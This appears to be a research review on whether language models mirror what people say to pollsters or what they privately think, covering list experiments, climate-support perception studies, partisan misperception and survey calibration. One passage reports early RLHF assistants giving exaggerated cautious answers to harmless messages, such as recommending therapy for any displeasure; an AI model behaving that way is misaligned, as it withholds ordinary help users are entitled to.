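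Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, used descriptions of invented people to compare eleven models with human respondents. In one of their four experiments, about 500 Germans imagined they were landlords and rated how likely they would be to invite various applicants to view a property. The descriptions varied several characteristics, including occupation, hobby and gender, so respondents could not easily tell which one the researchers cared about. Their answers should therefore be closer to their private opinions than answers to a direct question about prejudice would be.

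The table shows how ratings of trans applicants differed from ratings of men who were not trans, on a five-point scale. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower and trans men 0.20 points lower.

| Model | Trans women, base | Trans women, post-trained | Trans men, base | Trans men, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
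| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.18 | +0.05 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Llama 70B fits the explanation that post-training causes the bias. Its base version reproduced people's ratings almost exactly, and its post-trained version slightly favoured trans applicants. But no other model changed by more than 0.08 points after post-training, and Mistral favoured trans applicants before any post-training. Base models also gave many invalid answers, so their figures come from less data.

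Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" prompt approved answers that models learned in post-training. Their evidence is that the same models still showed stereotypes on two other tests, one with multiple-choice questions and one in which they continued sentences from Wikipedia. But the multiple-choice results do not consistently support the idea that post-training hides prejudice. When a question did not give enough information to answer it, post-training reduced stereotyped choices for both Qwen pairs but increased them for Mistral and the smaller Llama. The base versions of Mistral and the smaller Llama may have scored low only because their answers were close to random.

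Less varied answers could also be mistaken for social desirability bias. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models' simulated interview answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as base models' answers, using a measure based on shared two-word phrases. If post-training makes a model give the most common answer more often, the signed gap will rise wherever that answer is also the approved one. A good comparison of base and post-trained models would therefore include questions where the approved answer is unpopular, such as those about gender roles.

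A model that accurately reproduces survey totals may not react to questions as people do. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), an early comparison of nine models, found that models better at the first task were generally not better at the second. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 also reacted differently to changes in survey wording.

### What raters reward

Human raters could introduce the bias by giving high ratings to answers they think they ought to prefer. The people they work for can see their ratings, so the ratings may differ from what the raters privately think. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes one developer's selection process, which tested how well candidates could recognise potentially offensive content and write carefully about sensitive subjects. Raters chosen this way would probably reward caution more than a random sample of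 the public would, even if they were all sincere.

Rewarding a model for caution can also change how it responds to messages that pose no danger. When Anthropic trained early assistants on human ratings, many versions gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The developers blamed too much emphasis on harmlessness and partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for help.

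There is evidence that human ratings can be systematically wrong, but not specifically that raters reward socially approved answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two datasets of human ratings that raters who contradicted themselves shifted the results in a consistent direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. These raters may have had no settled opinion, or may have understood the question differently each time. A direct test of social pressure would randomly vary whether raters believed the developer could see their individual choices, much as Braghieri did with students' opinions.

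Raters' politics may also matter less than it seems. Developers often use ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that every open reward model tested scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained their own reward models on truthfulness data without explicitly political content, and found the same lean in 11 of 12 cases. Raters' political preferences can't easily explain that result. These reward models were built from pretrained language models, so the lean may have come from the pretraining corpus.

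The example answers that developers use at the start of post-training may have more influence than the ratings that follow. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about contested subjects as training progressed. After Llama 3 3B was trained to imitate answers from real conversations with ChatGPT, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With a different set of examples, neutral answers barely increased and supportive ones rose by 15 points.

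Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changed the models' positions less, because both answers in a pair tended to take the same side. But one training method raised the share of supportive answers about climate change by 27 points, and this stage could also change positions substantially when the researchers created pairs that took opposite sides. Bhatia and colleagues did not compare these positions with public opinion, but their results suggest that a model can learn to answer cautiously about a subject by copying an earlier chatbot, without any rater rewarding it for caution on that subject.

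### List experiments on the models themselves

If models avoid socially disapproved answers to direct questions, they might answer indirect questions differently. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 with a list experiment, a method also used on people. The control list contained two true statements, such as that dolphins are mammals, and two false ones, such as that the Earth is flat. The treatment list added a fifth statement, that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Each model reported only how many statements it agreed with, 100 times for each list.

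Adding the statement about mass surveillance raised the average count for all three models. The other three statements also raised Claude's and Gemini's counts but hardly changed GPT-5's. When Chupilkin asked for a direct yes or no, Claude approved of none of the four statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of surveillance. Adding a placebo statement, that the Sun rises in the west, did not raise any model's count, so the models were not simply giving higher numbers for longer lists.

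A list experiment keeps a person's answer private because nobody knows how many of the harmless statements apply to that person. For Claude and Gemini, the correct count for the control list was obviously two, so a count of three on the treatment list amounted to openly endorsing the sensitive statement. The privacy that makes people more candid therefore can't explain why the models answered differently, and the result doesn't show that they privately approve of torture but won't admit it.

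A simpler explanation is post-training. Developers train models on many direct questions about torture and very few that ask for a count of statements, so the cautious answer may not carry over to the counting format. Models may also treat "torture can sometimes be justified" as a factual claim about whether any conceivable exception exists when it appears among claims about dolphins and the shape of the Earth. The placebo doesn't rule this out, because a plainly false statement is easy to reject in any format.

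A list experiment's estimate also means something different for a model than for a survey sample. If an experiment on 1,000 people gives an estimate of 30%, about 300 of them hold the view. If it gives 30% for a model, the model counted the extra statement in about 30% of its runs on one prompt. More runs would make that figure more precise but wouldn't show what the model would do with another prompt. Chupilkin warns against treating the results as a model's "true beliefs" and interprets them as tendencies that may appear in some contexts. The results are also not evidence of people's private opinions, because he asked the models for their own views, not for estimates of other people's.

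## Predicting what people believe others think

Asking a model about second-order beliefs can show whether it distinguishes what people think from what they seem to think. Suppose 70% of a country's people support a policy, but the average person guesses that only 40% do because supporters rarely say so. A model that took public writing at face value would make the same mistake, putting support near 40%, and would have no reason to give a different figure for perceived support. A model that puts actual support at about 70% and perceived support at about 40% must have some other information.

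That information could be knowledge of how silence misleads people, but there are simpler possibilities. The training data may include reports that people underestimate support for the policy, or the model may have learned that people's guesses about percentages tend toward the middle of the scale. The test also has the practical advantage that an ordinary survey should measure second-order beliefs fairly well, because people have less reason to misreport what they think their neighbours believe than what they believe themselves.

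### Climate action in 125 countries

The largest test uses a survey that the polling company Gallup conducted in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, then how many out of 100 other people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43% (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024, *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*). In every country, the average guess was lower than the share who told interviewers they would give.

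In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate the average guess in each country. Some prompts gave only the country's name. Others added the share of people who had said they were willing, and the fullest prompts also included average age, education, religiosity, income, inequality and temperature. The table shows each model's average error in percentage points and, in the last column, how far its estimates were below actual stated willingness on average. In the survey, people's guesses were 28.7 points below stated willingness on average, with every country weighted equally.

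| Model | Error with name only | Error with name and willingness | Error with all data | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 14.2 |

When given all the data, Claude did about as well as an ordinary regression, which had an error of 4.8 points. The regression was fitted to people's guesses in other countries, while Claude's prompt contained no such examples.

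Including the willingness figure made Claude and Llama more accurate but GPT-4o mini much less accurate. Powdthavee and Geiger found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave the figure too much weight, so their estimates of what people believed about others were too close to what people had said about themselves. Both models partly confused the two, which is the error the test should reveal. Their estimates were still well below the willingness figure, but only by about half as much as they should have been.

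The results with only a country's name are harder to interpret, because the study did not ask the models to estimate willingness as well. A model that wrongly thought 43% of people would give 1% of their income, and that also confused the two questions, would have done well.

### What a constant guess achieves

People's guesses differ little between countries. According to the national averages that Andre and colleagues published, someone who answered 41% for every country would be off by 5.4 points on average. That matches Claude's result when given the country's name and willingness, and is better than any model's result with the name alone. A straight line fitted to willingness would be off by 4.0 points on average. Both calculations are fitted to the survey's own results, so they are not real predictions. But they show that most of the task is getting the overall level right, which a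 model could do by remembering the widely reported figure of 43%.

The comparison also casts doubt on one of the study's main results, a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's predicted gaps and the real ones. Let W be the share of people in a country who say they are willing, B their average guess about others, and B̂ the model's estimate of that guess. The two gaps are

real gap = W − B, predicted gap = W − B̂.

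W appears in both gaps, and the researchers supplied it to the model. Where W is high, both gaps will tend to be large even if B̂ contains no information about the country. If B̂ is 41% everywhere, the correlation is 0.82, which is higher than Claude's. But if a model subtracts the same number of points from W in every country, it predicts the same gap everywhere, so its predictions cannot correlate with the real gaps. Gemini came close to this, and its correlation was 0.15. The average errors in the table do not have this problem, because W cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other.

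### Removing and falsifying the data

To find out how the models reached their estimates, Powdthavee and Geiger removed one kind of information at a time from the full prompt. Without the willingness figure, Claude's error rose by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2. Removing the other information barely affected Claude. They conclude that these models estimate beliefs about others by starting from people's own willingness and adjusting downward. People seem to do something similar, assuming that others resemble them but are somewhat less generous.

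The researchers then gave the models false information. In the 114 of 125 countries where most people were willing, they replaced the true figure with 15%. In the rest, they replaced it with 75%. The average error rose by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. For Claude it rose by only 0.8, which could be due to chance. In another test, they swapped the names of rich and poor countries in the data. In a third, they replaced high GDP figures with low ones and vice versa. Neither of these changes affected any model's error by more than a point.

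Powdthavee and Geiger interpret these results as evidence that the models reason from the data instead of recalling facts about each country. Claude's small response to the false willingness figures suggests otherwise. If its average error was about 5 points before the change and 6 after, its estimates moved by at most about 11 points on average, even though the figure in the prompt fell by over 50 points in most countries. Claude may have predicted that people would overestimate so small a share, but it may also have ignored an implausible number and relied on what it had already learned. Swapping the names is also a weak test, because a model that answers about 41% for every country would pass.

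The models might have seen the survey's results in training. The article appeared in February 2024, and the training data for Claude, Llama and Gemini ended between July 2024 and January 2025. The article's supplement lists willingness and average guesses for all 125 countries in a table, though Powdthavee and Geiger describe the national figures as available only in a chart and on an interactive website, and think the models are unlikely to have learned them. They told the models not to use memorised statistics about "pluralistic ignorance", which may have given the models a clue that the answer should be well below the willingness figure.

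GPT-4o mini provides better evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. Its training data ended in October 2023, before the survey's results came out, but its error was still only 9.0 points when it was given just the country's name. It could, however, have learned from earlier research that people underestimate support for climate action.

### Poorer countries and other questions

All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Internet access accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in a model's errors, and GDP per person for 11% to 27%. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to training data that contains less text from such countries.

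Missing text may not be the only reason the models' errors are larger in poorer countries. In the table in Andre and colleagues' supplement, the gap between willingness and perceived willingness is also larger in those countries. Gemini's predicted gaps were too small on average and varied only about half as much as the real ones, so its errors would be largest where the real gaps were largest, however much text it was trained on. Gemini also had the strongest relationship between error and income. A lack of text is a more plausible explanation for Claude, whose predicted gaps were about the right size on average.

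The models' ranking also changed with the subject. Powdthavee and Geiger tested them on 24 questions about climate policy and concern from three American surveys, again asking them to predict what people thought others believed. Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's 17.0. Gemini gave no usable answers, probably because of a safety filter.

### How sincere is the 69%?

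People may overstate their generosity to an interviewer, which would make the gap between 69% and 43% too large. Andre and colleagues cite an earlier online survey of about 2,000 Americans that compared people's answers with their behaviour. When asked to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, people who had said they would give 1% of their income gave the charity $81 more than those who had said they would not. Researchers in this field routinely make such comparisons, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. The comparisons show that the answer is related to behaviour, but many people who said yes might still refuse to pay every month.

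People who answer online do not face an interviewer, so they should feel less pressure to seem generous. This made little difference in the United States, where 45% were willing in the online survey and 48% in Gallup's. It seems to have made a large difference in Germany. For *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026) asked 1,599 German politicians, or possibly their staff, what share of the population would give 1%. The average guess was 29 points below the share who said they would in an online sample and 56 points below the share in Gallup's telephone sample. Stated willingness must therefore have been about 27 points lower online, at roughly 41% compared with 68%.

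The online survey was later and recruited people differently, so the presence of an interviewer may explain only part of the difference between the two surveys. But Gallup's German respondents guessed on average that 39.5% of others were willing, almost the same as the online result. If the online answers are closer to private opinion, Germans judge one another quite accurately on this question, and there is little pluralistic ignorance to predict.

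*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes a study by Kevin Tiede and colleagues that also found a much smaller gap. In one of its surveys, 37% said they would give 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, and participants guessed on average that 34% would. When the researchers gave them the chance to donate, only 4% did, while participants guessed 23%. Participants slightly underestimated how many people said they would give, but greatly overestimated how many gave. The 4% does not measure private willingness to pay for climate action, because someone may sincerely be willing to pay without wanting to give money to this charity on the spot. Tiede told Milligan that the two figures are only partly comparable, and in a statement from the University of Erfurt he calls the evidence of broad support for climate protection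 "very robust".

Tiede and colleagues also found that people overestimated small percentages and underestimated large ones across a range of policies and behaviours. They attribute much of this error to the general difficulty of estimating proportions. That difficulty could explain part of Gallup's result even if nobody hid or misstated their views. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a bias toward 50% would not lower estimates from 69% to 43%, which is below 50%. Either the true share is lower than 69%, or something else makes people think others are unwilling.

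These doubts matter more for interpreting the gap than for the models' scores. Powdthavee and Geiger measured the models' errors against people's guesses, which are the same whether or not the 69% answered sincerely. But their prompts presented the survey figure as people's "actual willingness", so a model could estimate the guesses perfectly and still be wrong about how far those guesses were from private opinion.

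### Beliefs about the other party

American Democrats and Republicans often misjudge each other, which provides a different test. For *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, most with answers from 1 to 7. Respondents had placed themselves on each scale and then placed the two parties. The researchers asked six models to place the parties as well, and measured exaggeration with a number γ:

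estimate for a party = its supporters' average + γ × (its supporters' average − the other side's average).

If γ is 0, the estimate matches what the party's supporters said about themselves. γ averaged 0.44 for people. Among the models, it ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If Republicans average 4.5 on a scale and Democrats average 3.5, these values would put people's estimate of the Republican Party's position at 4.9, GPT-4's at 5.4 and Gemini Pro's at 6.2.

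The values varied widely between questions, so the averages are imprecise. The benchmark also came from ordinary Republicans, while people and models placed "the Republican Party". Someone who puts the party at 5.5 may be thinking of its politicians and may be right about them. This mismatch does not explain why the models gave more extreme answers than people did, because people and models answered the same question about the parties.

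A model that exaggerates can still be more accurate than people who exaggerate more. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption on a 1-to-5 scale, and to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' concern by 1.49 standard deviations, enough to make the average Republican seem opposed to green products instead of moderately supportive. Republicans' beliefs about Democrats were off by only 0.24 standard deviations.

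The researchers instructed chatbots to represent a typical member of each party and asked them the same questions. The Republican bot averaged 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic bot averaged 4.58, compared with 4.15 for real Democrats. Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The Republican bot was still more accurate than Democrats' own beliefs about Republicans, and Democrats' guesses improved after a ten-minute conversation with it. The Democratic bot was apparently less accurate than Republicans' guesses about Democrats, yet those guesses also improved slightly after Republicans talked to it.

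That last result suggests that the bots' scores do not fully reflect what they wrote in conversation. Lira Luttges and colleagues calculated the scores from next-word probabilities, not from written answers. This part of the study also had no control group, so some participants might have improved just by answering the questions a second time. The benchmark throughout was opinion reported in surveys, where people may claim to care more about green products than they do.

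Researchers who want to simulate partisans need a model to reproduce people's mistakes. For example, a model that describes Republicans more accurately than Democrats do would be a poor imitation of a Democrat. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models reproduce such mistakes, using questions about how people think the other party sees them. People usually think the other party judges them more harshly than it does, and the paper measures the size of this error in people and in simulated partisans. The table shows the results for Republicans. The simpler prompts listed a person's characteristics, including party, as questions and answers. The longer prompts contained a life story of several pages, which a model had produced in a simulated interview.

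| Source | Listed characteristics | Life story |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.77 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.50 | 1.06 |

Real Republicans expected Democrats to view them less favourably than Democrats did, with a gap of 1.18. Given only a list of characteristics, Llama got the direction wrong, and its simulated Republicans expected Democrats to view them more favourably than Democrats did. The two Qwen models got the direction right, but their gaps were almost four times as large as the human one. With life stories, all three models came closer to the human result, though Qwen2's gap was still more than twice as large.

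The life stories probably help because they give a model more information than a party label does. When Kang and colleagues used a second model to reject inconsistent passages, the distance between simulated and human answers fell by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. But language models wrote the stories, which may therefore contain assumptions about partisans that the models had learned from public text. A simulation that matches a known misperception after this much preparation might not predict one that nobody has measured.

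### Simulated groups that hide their views

Simulated people can also reproduce the process that leads to pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) used 100 scenarios about subjects such as returning to the office, drinking on campus and neighbourhood rules on leaf blowers. In each scenario, the same language model ran all 20 agents. The prompts gave 16 agents a private belief against the proposed policy and four a private belief in favour. Before the discussion, each agent answered a confidential question to check that it still expressed its assigned belief. Randomly chosen agents then spoke over two rounds, and each could see everything earlier speakers had written.

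Across eight models, the share of opponents who conformed in public ranged from 64% (GPT-4o mini) to 94% (Kimi-K2.7). The original prompts encouraged this by describing the policy as popular and giving opponents the goal of fitting in. When YS removed both instructions, the rates ranged from 52% to 92%. He concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction between agents, not from instructions to conform.

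The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The scenarios still described who had endorsed each policy, and the prompt used to generate most of them required this description to make disagreement socially risky. YS also scored statements by counting words such as "concerns" and "reasonable", and classified neutral statements as conformity. An agent that politely discussed both sides could therefore count as conforming without supporting the policy. On a sample from one model, human judges agreed with the automatic scores 82% of the time. Their ratings showed more conformity than the scores, so the method does not simply inflate the results, but much of what it measures may still be a polite, balanced style.

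After the first two rounds, a new message expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Open opposition then rose substantially in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. In a further test with four models, the message instead said that 80% of the group had opposed the policy in an anonymous poll. The poll result was accurate, but it was less effective for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 than a vague remark that several people had privately expressed concerns. Neither message changed Kimi-K2.7's behaviour. Accurate information did change behaviour in the Saudi study, but it came from researchers rather than another member of the group.

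YS suggests that simulations may make social norms look more stable than they are, because real norms can collapse suddenly once someone speaks out. That is possible, but the study has no human groups for comparison. People remember the dissenters who started movements, but cases where everyone ignored the dissenter are rarely recorded. We would need to run the same discussions with people to tell whether a success rate of 10% is too low.

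The experiment also cannot measure pluralistic ignorance in any real population, because the researcher chose how many agents would privately disagree. After the discussions, GPT-4o agents estimated on average that 49% of their group opposed the policy, and Kimi-K2.7 agents estimated 42%. Both figures are far below the 80% who were set to oppose it privately, but in a real workplace that share is what a researcher would want to find out. A simulation can show what a model writes once someone has supplied the share, and different models write very different things. A researcher who entered 30% instead would get another plausible discussion and could not tell from it which number was right.

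## Testing and correcting model estimates against private opinion

Researchers need a private measure of an opinion, such as a list experiment, a secret ballot or anonymous behaviour, to test whether a model has inferred what people hide from pollsters. A search found no studies comparing model estimates with list experiments. Chupilkin ran list experiments on models, but asked for the models' own views. The closest tests use elections.

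### Predicting elections

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with four OpenAI models. The researchers gave each model 3,880 profiles from a Czech survey. For each person, they multiplied the model's probability of voting by its probability of choosing each party, then added up the results. The best models' estimated vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, similar to the error in late pre-election polls.

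But when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its error was only 0.5 points. It had evidently learned the outcome in training, so we can't tell how much of the simulation's accuracy came from the profiles.

In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) avoided this problem by asking GPT to predict voting in the 2024 European elections before they took place. According to LMU's *Is human public opinion really “United in Diversity” in LLMs?* (2024), GPT overestimated turnout in Germany and underestimated support for the far right. A model that repeated socially approved answers would make both errors. However, GPT's predictions differed greatly from conventional polls, so it was not just reproducing what people tell pollsters. The profiles given to GPT came from survey participants, who may vote more than other people do, which could explain part of the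 turnout error.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined models' daily predictions of exit-poll answers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine model set-ups overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. Their median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls. Although the prompts asked about exit polls, the benchmark was five ordinary polls, so these errors are relative to the opinions people gave in surveys.

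Evidence from behaviour is also limited. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, researchers have so far compared simulated respondents with human behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games. The paper cites early evidence that simulated people's beliefs match what they share almost perfectly, while the link is moderate in real people. Models may therefore simulate people who act on what they say more consistently than real people do.

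### A comparison index

Suppose a researcher has three figures for the same question: the direct survey result *d*, the list estimate *l* and the model's estimate *m*. She can calculate

index = (m − l) / (d − l).

An index of 0 means the model matches the estimate of private opinion, and 1 means it matches survey opinion. For example, 40% of people might support a policy when asked directly, while the list estimate is 25% and the model's estimate is 37%. The index is then (37 − 25) ÷ (40 − 25), or 0.8, so the model is much closer to what people tell pollsters.

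This single result is weak evidence. With a margin of error of 9 points, private support could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 34%, which would put the index between 0.88 and 0.5. The model also makes errors unrelated to social pressure. Even the most accurate model that Bang and colleagues tested on new polls would typically be off by about 7 points here, so a model that tracked private opinion could answer 37% by mistake. If the error in the private estimate and the model's own error both follow a bell curve, an answer of 37% is only about three times as likely from a model that tracks survey opinion as from one that tracks private opinion.

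The index is more sensitive to chance errors when the gap between *d* and *l* is small. If *d* is 40%, *l* is 36% and *m* is 37%, the index is 0.25. If chance had raised the list estimate to 39%, the index would be −2, and at 41% it would be 4.

### Why noise favours one answer

Averaging the index over many questions would give too much influence to those with tiny gaps. It is safer to fit one line through the origin, using every question:

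slope = Σ (m − l)(d − l) / Σ (d − l)².

This has a subtler problem, because *l* appears in both differences. When chance makes the list estimate too low, *m* − *l* and *d* − *l* both increase, and when it is too high, both decrease. They therefore tend to move together even if the model tracks private opinion perfectly. Let *c* be the slope we would get without noise, G the average squared gap between survey and private opinion, and s² the variance of the error in the list estimates. With many questions, the slope will be close to

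(cG + s²) / (G + s²).

For a model that matches private opinion, *c* is 0, but noise in the list estimates raises the slope. If the true gaps are 10 points and the list estimates have a standard error of 4.5 points, the slope will be about 20 ÷ 120, or 0.17. If the gaps are 5 points, the slope will be 0.45, so the model will seem to be almost halfway to survey opinion. For a model that matches survey opinion, the slope is 1 however noisy the lists are. Noise can therefore make a model look more dependent on direct answers than it is, and adding questions doesn't remove the error.

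Bang and colleagues faced a related problem because they scored all their models against the same polls. Chance errors in a poll inflated each model's error and made the models' errors look more alike. Where the researchers knew the sample sizes, they subtracted the expected sampling variance. Subtracting s² for each question from both sums makes the same correction here.

A researcher can also split the people in each list experiment into two random halves and calculate a separate estimate from each. She then writes each term in the bottom sum as a product of two gaps, and uses one half's estimate in the first bracket of each sum and the other half's in the second. The halves' chance errors are unrelated, so they no longer create a false relationship.

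The paired lists in the Chilean survey would not work for this. Listo and colleagues gave both lists to the same people and chose harmless statements that would make the two counts rise and fall together. Each group saw the sensitive statement in only one list, so chance differences between the groups push the two estimates in opposite directions.

Neither method helps if list estimates are consistently too low, as the placebo tests in Russia suggest they can be. If true private support were 34% and careless answers lowered the list estimate to 25%, a model that correctly estimated support at 34% would score 0.6. A good test would therefore include placebo statements as well as sensitive ones.

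### Choosing the questions

A political lean in the model could also look like knowledge of private opinion. In Populace's 2024 survey, 52% of Americans said the government should close the border with Mexico, but the list estimate was 33%. For the statement that strong labour unions are good for the economy, the figures were 54% and 44%. If a left-leaning model underestimated support for closing the border and overestimated support for unions, its estimates would appear to match private opinion on the first question and direct answers on the second. The test needs questions with gaps in both political directions so that these errors can offset each other.

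The test also needs questions on which public and private opinion match. When Populace asked whether legal immigrants do more to help the country than hurt it, 64% agreed, both when asked directly and in the list estimate. Testers can use questions like this to measure how large the model's errors are when people have little to hide.

The questions should also be newer than the model's training data. Without inferring anything, a model could score 0 by remembering a list experiment or 1 by remembering a direct poll. News reports of direct polls are probably far more common, so memory would usually raise the index. Ideally, nobody would have published either figure before training ended, and the model would answer without searching the web. Bang and colleagues took similar precautions for ordinary polls. After settling their method, they applied it once to two new reports from November 2026,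 but only 53 of the 126 questions were missing from the earlier reports.

### Asking about public and private answers separately

When a researcher asks a model what percentage of people support a policy, the answer could refer to what people say or to what they think. She can ask separately what percentage would tell a pollster they support it and what percentage privately support it. In the earlier example, answers of 40% and 25% would show that the model distinguishes the two, while 40% for both would mean that it either hasn't learned about the gap or isn't using what it learned.

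The word "privately" may itself prompt a model to lower its estimate. A model that subtracted 15 points from every answer would do well on some sensitive questions, but it would be wrong on questions where public and private opinion are the same.

The difference between the model's public and private estimates may be more accurate than either estimate alone, because subtracting one from the other removes any error they share. Suppose the model estimates that 46% of people would tell a pollster they support the policy and that 34% privately do. Its private estimate is 9 points above the true figure of 25%. If the researcher instead subtracts the predicted gap of 12 points from the real survey result of 40%, she gets 28%, which is 3 points too high.

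Bang and colleagues tested this method on groups within a population. They took the real national result and added the model's predicted difference between the group and the whole population. This raised Claude Fable 5.2's estimates from the accuracy of a survey of 27 group members to that of a survey of 116, measured against survey answers. When the model's two errors are equal in size and have a correlation of ρ, the method multiplies its worth in respondents by

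1 / [2(1 − ρ)].

If a model's errors about public and private answers have a correlation of 0.8, using the model is equivalent to having 2.5 times as many respondents. If the correlation is below 0.5, the correction makes the estimate worse. Researchers would need list experiments to measure this correlation.

### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models directly on poll results. Their dataset, SubPOP, includes 3,229 training questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with the answers of 22 groups, such as Democrats or people living in the South. For each group and question, training reduced

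Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ and qₖ are again the real and the model's shares for option *k*. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The researchers then tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the survey answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
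|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

A uniform guess scored 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the others, while resampled human answers scored 0.031 and 0.033. Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance on Pew questions by 32 to 46%, though the averages in the table work out to 32 to 40%. The method also worked for groups not in the training data, such as people under 30. Training on a quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. The researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral's distance down to 0.07, still more than twice the human figure.

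All of these gains are in how closely the model matches survey answers. Training rewards the model for reproducing direct answers, so it also learns any misreporting they contain. If the model's estimate in the earlier example rose from 33% to 40%, its error relative to the survey would fall from 7 points to zero, but its distance from the list estimate would grow from 8 points to 15. Rewording prompts has the same limitation when researchers choose the wording that brings the model's estimates closest to a survey, as Chapala and colleagues did.

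A developer could train on list estimates instead. Random errors in these estimates would tend to average out over many examples, without the bias that affects the index. The main obstacle is the shortage of data. Blair and colleagues found only 487 list experiments from three decades, many of them imprecise. A model trained on them would also learn any artificial deflation in the estimates.

### Calibrating on a small human sample

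*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that fine-tuning requires many human answers and may fail on unfamiliar topics. Calibration instead uses a smaller human sample to correct the model's estimate. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people, and 50% of them support a policy. A researcher then surveys 200 real people and has the model simulate the same 200. If 44% of the real people and 52% of the simulated ones support the policy, the model's estimate is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 42%.

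This correction works even if the model is badly biased, provided the 200 people are a random sample of the population. But it removes only the errors that their answers reveal. If they overstate their support to the researcher, the corrected estimate will also be too high, and a larger sample will reduce the margin of error without removing that bias.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers can get valid estimates of causal effects from simulated participants. Social pressure can be less of a problem for these estimates, because a causal effect is a difference between two groups. If people in both groups overstate their support by 15 points, the difference is still correct, but an estimate of the level of support would be 15 points too high.

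Bang and colleagues combine human and model estimates by treating the model as extra respondents:

combined estimate = (n·x + w·m) / (n + w).

Here *n* people gave an average answer of *x*, and *w* is the number of respondents the model counts as. The best value of *w* is the number of respondents the model is actually worth. In their tests, adding a combination of models to 100 real respondents produced estimates as accurate as those from 123 respondents. They again measured accuracy against direct answers.

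A researcher who wants to estimate private opinion could use a list experiment as the human sample. For a view that 25% of people hold, a list experiment with 2,000 respondents is only about as precise as candid answers from 90 people. A model's estimate would therefore be a useful addition if it provided as much information about private opinion as candid answers from 25 people.

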